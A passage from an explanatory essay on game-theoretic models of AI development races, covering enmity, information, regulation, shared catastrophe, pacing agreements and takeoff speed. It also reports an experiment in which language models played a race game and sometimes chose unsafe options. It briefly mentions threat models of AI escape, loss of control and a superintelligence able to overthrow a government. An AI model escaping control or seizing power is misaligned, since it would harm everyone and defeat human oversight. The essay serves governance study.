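| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

### Enmity and the number of teams

Lower enmity never makes the race more dangerous in this model. In a two-team race with µ = 1, halving enmity removes the danger when neither team knows either team's capability, and cuts the danger from 67% to 42% when both teams know both capabilities. To reduce enmity, Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, merging projects and sharing technologies or discoveries. The model doesn't account for Alexander's worry that shared discoveries also reach careless outsiders.

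Adding teams usually increases the danger. When nobody knows who is ahead, each of five teams has only a 20% chance of winning, so its own carelessness will seldom matter. But winning is worth as much as before, so each team has the same temptation to cut corners and less reason to resist it.

Adding teams can instead lower the risk when teams know only their own capabilities and µ is high. With e = 0.5 and µ = 5, the chance of disaster falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and the most capable of five teams is rarely weak.

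Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also find that having more firms is dangerous, but for a different reason. In their model, firms divide a fixed pool of resources between speed and safety, and when more firms share the pool, more of it goes to speed. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it also makes disaster more likely depends on the number of firms. When there are few, extra resources can let them work on both speed and safety, according to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. Neither model uses data from real laboratories. But the two represent the race differently and both show that more firms means more danger in most cases, so this conclusion is less likely to depend on one convenient assumption.

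### Information about rivals

Surprisingly, teams are safest when they don't know how capable they or their rivals are. A team that knows it is weak cuts corners to compensate, and a leader that knows its rival is close also cuts corners. Without this knowledge, a team has no special reason to take a risk.

Whether it also helps teams to know their rivals' capabilities depends on enmity (e) and µ. With e = 0.5 and µ = 1, a leader that knows its rivals' capabilities chooses complete safety if it is ahead by at least 0.5. A team that knows only its own capability would need a capability of 1.5 to make the same choice, which no team has. Knowing about rivals therefore lowers the chance of disaster from 56% to 42%.

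The effect reverses when capability matters much more than corner-cutting. With two teams, e = 1 and µ = 10, the chance of disaster is about 1% if teams know only their own capabilities and 10% if they know everyone's. In the first case, a disaster requires both teams to be weak, which is rare when capabilities vary so widely, while in the second it requires only that the teams be close in capability.

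Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the highest score always wins. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) let luck affect who wins. A parameter they call decisiveness sets how much a higher score improves the chance of winning. In a two-way race, a lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning if decisiveness is 1, 73% if it is 10, and practically 100% if it is 100. As decisiveness rises without limit, the model becomes the same as Armstrong and colleagues'.

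Luck makes racers more careful, since giving up safety buys an advantage that probably won't decide the race. Racers who know nothing are still at least as safe as those who know only their own capability, but knowing everyone's capability is now safer than knowing only their own unless the race is highly decisive. In one simulated race with high enmity, this reversed above a decisiveness of about 6, where a lead of 0.1 gives a 65% chance of winning. The warning about too much information therefore applies mainly near the end of a race, when everyone knows what they have to build and a small advantage decides the winner.

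Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were making missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States rapidly built more missiles, then learned in 1961 that it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. This is a good example of a country racing because it wrongly thought it was behind. It is weaker evidence about safety, because it mostly concerns how many missiles the two countries built rather than what precautions they gave up.

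### One choice, made at the same moment

In the original model, all teams choose their safety levels simultaneously and never revise them, so no team can commit first. If two teams know nothing about capabilities, with e = 1 and µ = 1, and A publicly commits to complete safety before B chooses, B's best reply is a safety level of 0.82. A then wins only a third of the races, but its expected payoff rises from 0.25 to 0.33 because its AI always works and B is more careful than before. The chance of disaster drops from 50% to 12%. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find a similar effect in their own model, where rivals slow down if a firm can convince them that it will be cautious. These benefits require B to believe the promise, which B has reason to doubt because A would do better still by breaking it in secret.

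Real developers also watch each other and adjust as they go. A lab that discovers its next model is dangerous might spend more on safety than it had planned. This is one reason to doubt that teams are better off not knowing their own progress. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models rivals that can change speed at any moment.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) put 338 people into two-player races to test how people behave when they can respond. In each round, a safe choice moved a player one step forward, while an unsafe choice moved them a step and a half and paid more immediately. Unsafe choices also raised the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A race lasted at least five rounds and then had a one-in-five chance of ending after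 each further round.

The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was higher, but they found no significant difference between the 60% and 90% groups. People's general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices either. The best predictor was the rival's previous choice, with players more likely to choose the unsafe option after their rival had done so. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, although this was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. The researchers looked for both patterns only after their original predictions had failed, so the patterns still need to be confirmed in another experiment. The setback in this experiment hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas a disaster in Armstrong's model hurts everyone. Still, the result fits the gradual process that Armstrong and colleagues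 had in mind, in which each team lowers its safety a little in response to the others.

### Unequal teams

The model gives all the teams the same enmity, but the danger can change if their enmities differ. If A has an enmity of 0 and B an enmity of 1, A chooses complete safety, B chooses 0.82, and the chance of disaster is again 12%. If both had an enmity of 0.5, there would be no danger. The average enmity is the same in both races, so a single hostile team can make a race dangerous even when the average would be safe if both teams shared it.

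More seriously, the model leaves out teams that misjudge the risk, as Alexander's Dr. Amoral does. Suppose he races Dr. Good with µ = 1, neither knows who is ahead, and he takes no precautions because he expects his AI to be fine. Disaster is certain if he wins, so Dr. Good's payoff comes only from winning and equals s(1 − s)²/2, which is highest when s is 1/3. Dr. Good therefore gives up two thirds of the possible safety, even with an enmity of 0. The chance of disaster is 93%, compared with 50% for two hostile teams that understand the danger. In this version of the race, changing Dr. Amoral's mind about the risk would lower the chance of disaster far more than making him less hostile to Dr. Good.

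*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose whether to pause or race, where racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. At some levels of the stakes, both states would pause if each trusted the other to do so. At others, the leader pauses while the weaker state races, hoping to overtake it.

### Losers, regulators and bystanders

In the original model, only the winner can cause a disaster. But AIs can cause harm during development, and the losing team may have run dangerous tests too. Emery-Xu and colleagues extend their model so that the loser's safety also counts, which makes both sides less careful. In the two-team race with e = 1 and µ = 1, where neither side knows its capability and the higher score always wins, safety drops from 0.5 to 0.25 if the loser's precautions matter as much as the winner's. The chance of disaster rises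 from 50% to 75%. Teams take fewer precautions because their own precautions still slow them down just as much but provide only half of their protection.

If a regulator could enforce a minimum safety of 0.8 in the same race, where only the winner's safety affects the chance of disaster, both teams would choose exactly 0.8. The chance of disaster would fall to 20%, and each team's expected payoff would rise from 0.25 to 0.4. Bueno de Mesquita similarly suggests that companies may call for regulation because common rules reduce the pressure to keep pace with rivals. Customers can also punish carelessness. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), a team that ignores precautions may be found out, and then nobody adopts its product.

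The model optimistically assumes that a disaster hurts the team responsible as much as anyone else. That may be true of extinction, but many smaller harms fall on outsiders. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio et al.) notes that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are delayed, spread over many people or hard to trace. A developer would cut more corners on those risks than the model predicts.

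### Learning during the race

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a draft paper, models a race between two states that learn about a technology as they compete. Each state has one of three levels of knowledge and may move up a level after each period. It can wait or deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build. At the second level, it can also deploy a weaker version that it understands better. Deployment at the third level is completely safe, so a state can benefit from waiting.

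In Armstrong's model with full information, a neck-and-neck race is the most dangerous. Stafford and colleagues find that a race with a clear leader can be worse. A state that is slightly behind and badly wants to win may gamble on technology it barely understands. If it catches up, it can get the same performance from a version it understands better, so it takes less risk. Having a clear leader makes the race more dangerous only if enmity is high and the weaker state has a reasonable chance of winning with what it has, because a state that doesn't much mind losing waits and one that is hopelessly behind gives up.

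*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that first-mover advantage can lead firms to deploy too early. But firms may also hold back to let a rival run the risky experiment and learn from the result, which can even slow the race down.

### Does cheaper safety make racers bolder?

If the difficulty gap leads teams to cut corners, the obvious remedy is to reduce the time needed to make AGI safe. In Armstrong's model this always helps, or at worst makes no difference. In the earlier example, two teams with e = 1 have finishing dates that vary over 12 months. If they know nothing about capabilities, each spends 6 months on safety, however long complete safety would take. Those 6 months achieve a safety level of 0.25 if complete safety takes 24 months, 0.5 if it takes 12, and 1 if it takes 6. Safety research can therefore increase the protection teams achieve in that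 time, even though rivalry still determines how much time they spend.

Stafford and colleagues find that safer technology can encourage people to take risks they would otherwise have avoided, an effect known as risk compensation. In one of their examples, enmity is 0.3, one state is a level ahead, and the weaker, better-understood version of the technology has a 5% chance of causing a disaster each time a state deploys it. If the most powerful version has a 25% chance, then in the safest equilibrium both states wait while one is behind, and they use the better-understood version if they draw level. With the paper's other figures, the overall chance of disaster is about 4%. If safety research reduces the danger of the most powerful version from 25% to 16%, both states deploy it immediately, and the overall chance rises to about 17%. Even if the research reduced the danger to 5%, the lowest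 value the example allows, the overall chance would still be slightly above 5%.

The two models give different results because their competitors behave differently before safety improves. In Armstrong's model, teams never abandon the race, so a safety improvement can only make the winning AI safer. In Stafford's, states may be holding back the dangerous technology altogether, and a modest improvement can lead them to use it. Improvements are more likely to help when enmity is high, because bitter rivals would have deployed the technology anyway.

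Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes a related model by Trager, Dafoe and three colleagues, in which developers trade safety against performance. Competition can cancel the whole benefit of a safety breakthrough, because developers respond by building riskier and more powerful systems. But the breakthrough increases danger overall only under restrictive assumptions, and Modeling Cooperation considers that outcome highly unlikely in reality. If developers are already pushing performance as far as they can, safety improvements always reduce the risk. Emery-Xu and colleagues don't directly test the effect of making safety cheaper.

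Helping careful developers can backfire in a similar way. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) finds that subsidising a developer that takes safety much more seriously than its rivals usually makes the race safer, but subsidising one that is only somewhat more careful often makes it more dangerous.

Risk compensation is therefore most worrying for systems that developers are withholding. A technique that made a shelved model such as GPT-6.1 Astra just safe enough to release would make each use less dangerous, but customers would then start using it. The same technique would be much more likely to help if the company was going to release the model anyway.

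## Whether a danger shared by all restrains the race

If a catastrophe would destroy every competitor, each has a selfish reason to be careful. A common reply is that one side's care achieves nothing. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, summarizes the reasoning that if one side doesn't build AGI, the other will, and that would be worse, so neither can stop. Economists who model the question disagree about whether a greater danger restrains a race or has no effect on it.

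### When the danger outweighs the gain from speed

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that choose their pace simultaneously. Each can keep to a baseline pace or accelerate by giving less priority to reducing risk. The country that develops AGI first receives a payoff of A, and the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of finishing first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance drops to x. Acceleration by either country also reduces both countries' payoffs by c, the expected loss from a catastrophe.

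Suppose A is 12, B is 2 and x is 0.2. If its rival stays slow, a country that accelerates raises its chance of finishing first from 50% to 80%. Finishing first is worth 10 more than finishing second, so the extra speed is worth 0.3 × 10 = 3. The table shows both countries' payoffs, with country 1's listed first, for a small danger and a larger one.

| Country 1, country 2 | c = 2 | c = 5 |
|---|---|---|
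| Baseline, baseline | 7, 7 | 7, 7 |
| Baseline, accelerate | 2, 8 | −1, 5 |
| Accelerate, baseline | 8, 2 | 5, −1 |
| Accelerate, accelerate | 5, 5 | 2, 2 |

When c is 2, this is a prisoner's dilemma, and the countries end up with 5 each instead of 7. When c is 5, a country that accelerates while its rival stays at baseline gets 5 instead of 7, so "both baseline" is an equilibrium as well as "both accelerate". This makes it a coordination game, like the earlier testing example with the larger harm.

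The switch happens when c exceeds (0.5 − x)(A − B), which is 3 here. The danger therefore only has to outweigh what a country gains by accelerating, which is never more than half the advantage of finishing first (10 here). A 5% chance of losing something worth 100 would be enough.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a race to superintelligence already has this structure, which they call a trust dilemma. They start from two assumptions usually made by people who want the United States to race: that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, and that states act rationally to survive. They argue that these assumptions also make the race extremely dangerous, because it raises the risk of war between great powers and of losing control of the AI. States that want to survive should then prefer to cooperate, provided they can trust each other.

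That trust remains necessary however great the danger. If country 2 accelerates, both countries pay c regardless of what country 1 does, and country 1 still gains 3 by accelerating too. With c at 1,000, country 1 gets −993 if it accelerates and −996 if it holds back. A large danger makes joint restraint stable, but it doesn't make restraint worthwhile against a rival that is racing. Abraham and colleagues conclude that countries need ways to verify that the other side is holding back. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) finds that adding risks that build up over time to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

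### Repeated choices

Abraham and colleagues also extend their model to a series of rounds, in which countries can revise their pace and any round might produce AGI. Suppose AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round. Until it arrives, a country earns 1 per round from ordinary AI if both keep to the baseline, 0.5 if both accelerate, and 1.5 if it alone accelerates. The other numbers stay the same, with c at 2, so a single round would be a prisoner's dilemma.

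If the rival never reacts, a country expects a total of 21.5 from accelerating throughout and 16 from keeping to the baseline. If the rival instead keeps to the baseline until it sees a breach and then accelerates for good, accelerating is worth only 10.7, because the country gets one good round followed by many bad ones. Both countries can therefore hold back even though the danger is too small to restrain them in a single round.

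The threat works only if there will probably be time to carry it out. If AGI has an 80% chance of arriving in the next round, breaking away is worth 7.73 and holding back is worth 7.25. Countries that have cooperated for years could therefore start racing when they think AGI is close.

### Why the danger can cancel out

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, studies the end of a race, when two players are each able to deploy AGI. Whoever deploys first is the leader and the other is the follower. AGI is worth V and costs I to deploy. It is safe with probability π, and if it is unsafe, each player loses D. The follower gets a share S of the value of a safe AGI. The payoffs are:

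- Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

A player deploys when leading has a higher payoff than following. Both payoffs include the same expected loss from a catastrophe, (1 − π)D, so it cancels out and the difference between them is (1 − 2S)πV − I. The player therefore deploys when V is greater than I/((1 − 2S)π), regardless of D.

With I = 10, π = 0.8, S = 0 and D = 100, a player deploys once AGI is worth more than 12.5, but the leader's expected payoff is positive only if AGI is worth more than 37.5. Tan calls the range between these values the suicide region. If AGI is worth 30, for example, the expected payoff is −6 for the leader and −20 for the follower. Each player would rather be the leader, although both would get 0 if nobody deployed.

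| Loss to each player (D) | A player deploys to beat its rival above | The leader breaks even at | The two players together break even at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12.5 | 37.5 | 62.5 |
| 400 | 12.5 | 112.5 | 212.5 |

When D rises from 100 to 400, the suicide region widens from 25 to 100. Players deploy once AGI is worth 12.5 in both cases, but AGI has to be worth much more to justify the greater danger. Safety research narrows the region. If it raises π to 0.95 while D stays at 100, the region runs only from about 10.5 to 15.8.

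The danger no longer cancels out if a player thinks its own AI is safer than its rival's. Suppose it believes its own AI has an 80% chance of being safe and the rival's has a 70% chance. If D is 100, letting the rival go first adds 10 to the player's expected loss, which equals the cost of deployment. The player would then deploy even an AGI with no economic value. A larger D would give it more reason to go first, and if both players think this way, both hurry.

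Tan also argues that a warning shot, meaning a serious accident that humanity survives, would do little to slow a race. It might convince the players that D is larger, but D doesn't affect when they deploy. However, an accident could make them less confident that their own AI is safe. If π fell from 0.8 to 0.5, the minimum value at which they deploy would rise from 12.5 to 20, because an AGI that is more likely to fail is less attractive. This would restrain them somewhat, but they would still deploy an AGI worth 30.

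### Making the leader pay, or share

To make the danger matter again, Tan proposes a cost that falls only on the player who deploys. A regulator could require developers to put money into an escrow account or a catastrophe bond beforehand, because nobody could collect it after an extinction. A developer that deployed AGI without an independent safety certificate would lose the money, whether or not a disaster followed.

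In Tan's formula, the leader's liability must be twice the loss each player would suffer, since its AGI endangers both. With D at 100, a liability of 200 raises the point of deployment from 12.5 to 62.5, where the two players together break even. The leader pays this liability only if its AGI proves unsafe, which happens 20% of the time here. Under the proposed rule, an uncertified developer would certainly lose its deposit, so a deposit of 40 would have the same effect.

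Even so, no company or state could post a deposit large enough to cover human extinction. Tan accepts this and regards the rule as a guide for smaller disasters, adding that any liability makes early deployment less attractive. Enforcement is also a problem, because a national regulator can make two domestic companies pay, but no regulator has authority over two rival states. A player that expects to lose everything if its rival wins might also be willing to forfeit the deposit.

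Sharing the prize can restrain the race by making it less bad to come second. If the follower receives 40% of the value of a safe AGI, a player again waits to deploy until the AGI is worth 62.5. This is also the leader's break-even point, so competition no longer pushes the leader to deploy at a loss. The share needed to achieve this rises with the danger, to 47% if D is 400. With an equal split, the leader pays for deployment and gets no more than the follower, so neither player has any reason to hurry.

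A windfall clause, a commitment to share exceptionally large profits from AI, could give the losers a share. But Tan assumes that the winner of the race would dominate everyone else, and a winner that powerful could refuse to pay. The promise of a share restrains competitors during the race only if they believe they will receive it.

Tan is more cautious than Abraham and colleagues about verification. If monitoring shows that a rival is far from being able to deploy, the leader can safely take its time. But near the end of the race, a lagging player could learn from the same monitoring that it is about to lose and rush out an unsafe system. Tan therefore recommends combining verification with a shared prize.

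### Rivals that can slow down

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh model a race between two firms, each of which can develop its AI at any speed from 0 to 1 and change speed at any time. There is no danger while the most capable AI is at or below a threshold, which safety research raises at a fixed speed g, slower than the firms' top speed. Above the threshold, the firms face a hazard, which is the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. The hazard may rise as AI moves further above the threshold. A catastrophe permanently ends both firms' profits.

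Pacing means slowing gains in AI capability so that safety work can keep up. In this example, firms that pace develop at half of full speed (g = 0.5) once they reach the threshold, and all firms discount future profits at 15% a year. A year of full-speed development raises a firm's own profits by 20% and lowers its rival's by 10%, so profits grow by 5% a year if both firms pace and by 10% if both race. For simplicity, the hazard is the same at any distance above the threshold. The table gives the value of each firm's future profits as a multiple of its current annual profit, when both start at the threshold.

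| Hazard above the threshold | Both pace | Both race | Stable outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% a year | 10 | 12.5 | Racing |
| 8% a year | 10 | 7.7 | Racing or pacing |
| 12% a year | 10 | 5.9 | Pacing |

The boundaries are at hazards of (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, where α is the rate at which a firm's own development raises its profits and β is the rate at which its rival's development lowers them. In this example, the boundaries are 5% and 10% a year.

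When the hazard is below 5% a year, the extra growth from racing is worth more to the firms than the profits they risk. Both prefer the race and would not sign an agreement to slow down even if someone could enforce it, so they aren't caught in a dilemma. A hazard of 3% a year adds up to a 45% chance of catastrophe within 20 years. The firms accept this because, in the model, they weigh only their own lost profits. If they also cared about the harm to everyone else, they would be more willing to slow down.

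Between 5% and 10%, both firms would rather pace, but each will race if it expects the other to. A firm that slows down alone gives up 10 percentage points of its own profit growth while its rival keeps advancing. As in Abraham and colleagues' coordination game, the outcome depends on what the firms expect of each other.

Above 10%, permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium, because avoiding the danger for a short time is worth more to the leading firm than the part of its lead that it gives up. The hazard depends on the most capable AI, so the leader can remove the danger for a while by slowing to the threshold's speed, even if its rival never slows down. The danger returns only when the rival catches up and passes the threshold.

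Firms that start too far above the threshold may race even when they would have paced from an earlier point. With a hazard of 8%, two equally capable firms will stop and wait for safety research to catch up if this takes less than about 2.3 years. If it would take longer, they keep racing, because waiting would mean giving up years of growth while still facing the danger from the AI they already have.

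Faster safety research makes pacing easier, since firms don't have to slow down as much. If g were 0.8 instead of 0.5, the boundaries would drop from 5% and 10% to 2% and 4%. The firms in this model cannot change g, but real developers also do safety research. If they race by moving staff and compute away from it, they also slow the threshold.

### Hidden progress

The analysis so far assumes that each firm can see how capable its rival's AI is. Fudenberg and Koh also consider the case where a firm sees its rival's new model only when the rival deploys it, some time after building it. A firm that has agreed to pace can then race in secret. By the time its rival finds out and starts racing too, the firm has a lead that the rival can't close.

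A longer delay increases this lead and strengthens the temptation. In the example above, firms can sustain pacing with a delay of up to about 2.1 years if the hazard is 6% a year, and up to about 8 years if it is 8%. Below 5%, they don't sustain pacing however short the delay, and above 10% they can sustain it however long the delay. The numbers depend on the invented profit rates, but secrecy matters most when the danger is only just large enough to make pacing worthwhile.

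Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies, such as the research group METR, could shorten the delay by reporting on models before release. This is a stronger case for openness about capabilities than the static race model gives, because firms that can respond to each other can use the information to check that a rival is keeping a bargain.

### What a player gains by holding back

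The disagreement over whether danger restrains a race comes largely from different assumptions about what happens when one player waits. Tan compares leading with following, which assumes that somebody is about to deploy. Suppose instead that when one player waits, the rival also waits with probability q, and then nobody deploys. If S is 0, a player then deploys when V exceeds (I + q(1 − π)D)/π.

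With Tan's earlier numbers and D at 100, this is 12.5 if the rival will certainly deploy, 25 if it is equally likely to deploy or wait, and 37.5 if it will certainly wait. If D is 400 and the rival is equally likely to do either, the result is 62.5. The danger cancels out only when waiting has no chance of preventing a deployment. Otherwise, a greater danger makes players more careful. Tan makes a related comparison with nuclear deterrence, where a country that doesn't attack can expect to survive, so a more destructive war gives it more reason to wait.

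Holding back can also make a country safer even if its rival accelerates. Abraham and colleagues assume that the loss from a catastrophe is the same whether one country accelerates or both do, and they acknowledge that changing this assumption would change the game. Suppose the loss is 5 if one country accelerates and 9 if both do. If its rival accelerates, a country gets −1 by keeping to the baseline and −2 by accelerating. If its rival keeps to the baseline, the country gets 7 by doing the same and 5 by accelerating, so it does better by holding back in either case.

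This seems plausible for laboratories that each train dangerous models, since two projects create more chances for an AI to escape than one. It is less plausible if the first superintelligence determines the outcome for everyone, because a second project would then add little danger. Tan's model fits a situation where a rival makes a single, decisive deployment that nobody can stop. Fudenberg and Koh's model fits a long series of AI systems whose developers can watch each other and change course.

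### Experiments with people

In the 338-person experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, the danger was private, so it was closer to Tan's liability than to a shared catastrophe. A player who suffered a setback lost everything they had earned in that race. The winner of each race received 100 units, worth £2, on top of small payments for every round, and players who tied received 50 units each.

For players in the group with a maximum risk of 90%, always choosing the unsafe option was a very bad strategy. In a race of nine rounds, the average length under the rules, two players who always chose the safe option would get 59 units each, while two who always chose the unsafe one could expect about 7. Occasional unsafe choices made more sense. A single one carried only a 10% risk of a setback and was enough to beat a rival who always chose the safe option.

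After the first round, people chose the unsafe option 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% when it was either 60% or 90%. This difference is weak evidence that people respond to danger. The researchers added the 10% group later, and 69% of its members were from South Africa, compared with 23% of the 60% group. The difference was no longer statistically significant after controlling for nationality and other characteristics.

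If raising a private penalty from 60% to 90% barely changes what people do, a regulator can't assume that higher liability will make developers proportionally more careful. But the players were strangers recruited online who risked a few pounds. A company with lawyers and insurers would probably consider the size of a penalty more carefully.

### Experiments with language models

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models play the same game. They compared 420 sequences of play, 60 from each of seven models, with 340 from the human experiment. The table shows how often each group chose the unsafe option in the first five rounds.

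| Players | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

GPT-5.4-nano's average was close to the human one, but the players behaved differently in ways the averages don't show. The researchers used a program to sort the sequences into eleven common patterns. People used all eleven, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's sequences fell into three mostly safe patterns and all of Claude Opus 5's fell into two. The players also responded to different things. The rival's last move was the best predictor for people and Claude Sonnet 5, while the maximum risk was the best predictor for two of the Gemini models.

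These choices may be weak evidence of how much the models value safety, because the models may not have understood the game well. Pham and colleagues tested the understanding of a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It correctly answered 97% of questions about the rules, but only 22% about how a move would change the state of the race and 17% about expected payoffs. They didn't report the same test for the seven models in the table, some of which may have understood the game much better. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano took more risks when it was behind, as people tended to. When the prompt described the company's executive as comfortable with risk, it took more risks when it was ahead.

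Researchers who use language models to simulate an AI race could therefore get a calm or reckless race depending on the model and the prompt. A small change to the human experiment, making both players lose their earnings if the winner suffered a setback, would give better evidence about shared danger. Comparing groups with different maximum risks would then show whether a greater shared danger makes people more careful. Hiding the rival's moves from half of the pairs would show how much of that care depends on being able to respond to them.

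## How the speed of takeoff changes the argument

The time it takes to get from AGI to superintelligence affects how much it matters who builds AGI first. Most of the race models so far treat the race as over once someone builds AGI, even though an AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual work is still some way short of superintelligence.

Takeoff is the transition from AGI to superintelligence, and its speed is separate from the date it begins. It could start soon but be slow, with AGI in 2027 and superintelligence in 2037, or start late but be fast, with AGI in 2045 and superintelligence three months later. A forecast that AGI is close therefore doesn't by itself support Sutskever's premise of a hard takeoff.

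The starting point is also blurry, because AI doesn't reach human level at everything at once. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents succeed without help in 79% of tasks that involve monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involve writing the code that runs finished models.

### The case for a fast takeoff

In the Slate Star Codex essay, Alexander pictured a hard takeoff as a toy AI that is as clever as a cow on 1 January and has started building a ring around the sun by 1 February. His main reason for taking this seriously came from evolution. It took about twenty million years to get from cows with sharp horns to early humans with sharp spears, but only tens of thousands more to get from spears to nuclear weapons. He suggested that on a scale of the evolutionary work behind each animal's intelligence, a cow might score 90, a chimpanzee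 99, *Homo erectus* 99.9 and a modern human 100. Nearly all the differences that matter in practice are close to the top, so an AI that climbed the scale at a steady rate would pass through them very quickly.

Alexander also thought that the limits on human intelligence were rather trivial. A brain has to fit through the birth canal, and faster-growing neurons might raise the risk of cancer. Computers don't have these limits, so once researchers know the basic principles, they might get from cow-level to human-level intelligence by simulating more neurons, and then to superintelligence by simulating ten times as many. This is harder than it sounds, because ten times as many neurons take roughly ten times the compute or more, which means building more data centres.

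Alexander was drawing on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which gives a more general reason. An AI improves at a rate equal to the effort and skill that go into improving it, divided by how hard it is to improve. Once AI does much of the research itself, each improvement adds to the effort available for the next one. Progress then accelerates as long as the effort grows faster than the difficulty.

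Suppose the first step in AI progress takes 12 months, and each step doubles the speed of research. If each step is 1.5 times as hard as the one before, it takes 1.5/2 = 75% as long. Ten steps then take about 45 months, and the tenth takes less than one month. If each step is instead 2.5 times as hard, it takes 125% as long as the one before, and the same ten steps take about 33 years. AI speeds up research by the same amount in both cases. A measured speed-up therefore can't show that takeoff will be fast without some idea of how quickly the problems get harder.

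### The case for a gradual takeoff

Christiano made the best-known case for a gradual takeoff in a 2018 essay, *Takeoff speeds*. He argued that before anyone builds an AI that can transform the world, somebody will probably build a slightly worse one that is already very valuable. Companies will use it, so the world will have changed a great deal by the time superintelligence arrives. A sudden jump would require some missing ingredient that turns a nearly useless AI into an extremely powerful one. Christiano also responded to the argument that human evolution is a precedent for such a jump. Evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for their ability to do science or build technology, so a sudden improvement in that ability is not very surprising. Developers, however, are trying to make AI useful at every stage, so its usefulness should rise more smoothly.

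The economist Robin Hanson, who debated the question with Yudkowsky in 2008, doubted that intelligence has a single secret for one team to discover. He argued that capable minds rely on many separate tools and pieces of knowledge, and that most innovation consists of small improvements by many people. A team that tried to make all these improvements alone would fall behind teams that bought, copied and traded them. In his view, a project that pulled slightly ahead would keep leaking what it had learned, and the whole economy would speed up together.

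AI's history since 2015 fits the gradual case better than it fits Alexander's cow. Developers have sold increasingly capable models for years, and none went from a toy to a superintelligence in a month. But gradual progress can still be fast. Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even that would be extraordinarily fast by historical standards. In the accelerating example above, each step is only a quarter shorter than the one before, yet the last three together take less than four months.

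In lectures published as *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), Christiano predicted that AI progress would become much faster within a year or two as AI starts to automate AI research. Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026) quotes a summary of Christiano's view that, without a slowdown, there is a one in three chance of a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year.

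### Takeoff, lead and safety time in months

What a careful developer can achieve depends on three lengths of time, measured in months: the takeoff (T), the developer's lead (L) and the extra time safety needs (S, here the whole difficulty gap). Suppose the leader could begin its takeoff in month 0 but first spends S months on safety. It finishes in month S + T, while a careless rival begins in month L and finishes in month L + T. The table shows the results for takeoffs of one month and five years.

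| L | S | T | Careful leader finishes | Careless rival finishes | The slower one's position when the faster one finishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3 | 1 | month 4 | month 7 | has not begun takeoff |
| 3 | 12 | 1 | month 13 | month 4 | has not begun takeoff |
| 6 | 3 | 60 | month 63 | month 66 | 95% of the way through |
| 3 | 12 | 60 | month 72 | month 63 | 85% of the way through |

As with the fixed delay earlier, the careful developer finishes first only if its lead is longer than the safety work. With L = 6 and S = 3, it finishes three months ahead. With L = 3 and S = 12, it would have to skip more than three quarters of the safety work to finish first. T doesn't affect who finishes first, because it adds the same amount of time for both developers.

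But the length of takeoff, T, greatly affects what second place is worth. In a one-month takeoff, the winner has the world's only superintelligence before its competitor has begun takeoff. In a five-year takeoff, the slower developer has an AI most of the way to superintelligence, other developers are probably close behind, and no single project decides the outcome.

Even in the first row, the careless rival finishes its unsafe AI three months after the leader finishes a safe one. Finishing first prevents a catastrophe only if the safe superintelligence can stop the unsafe one or protect people from it, and the leader is willing to use it that way. Alexander's story about Dr. Good assumes both.

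A long takeoff is also less reassuring if most of the progress comes at the end. In the example of the ten steps that last 45 months in total, a developer who stays nine months behind is three quarters of a step behind when the leader completes the first step and about five steps behind when the leader completes the tenth. The gap in steps grows because the leader makes far more progress per month by the end. Comparing T with L can therefore make rivals look closer than they will be near the end, unless they can copy the leader's advances, as Hanson expected.

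They may do this by theft. Suppose a careless rival steals the leader's AI in month 1 of the first row, while the leader is still working on safety. If the rival has the hardware, it can begin takeoff at once and finish in month 2, two months before the leader. Christiano told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that if a laboratory built very powerful AI and delayed deploying it for safety reasons, there was a good chance that the system or the techniques behind it would leak or be stolen. A leader with poor security can't count on using its whole lead for safety work.

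### Openness and cutting corners in a slow takeoff

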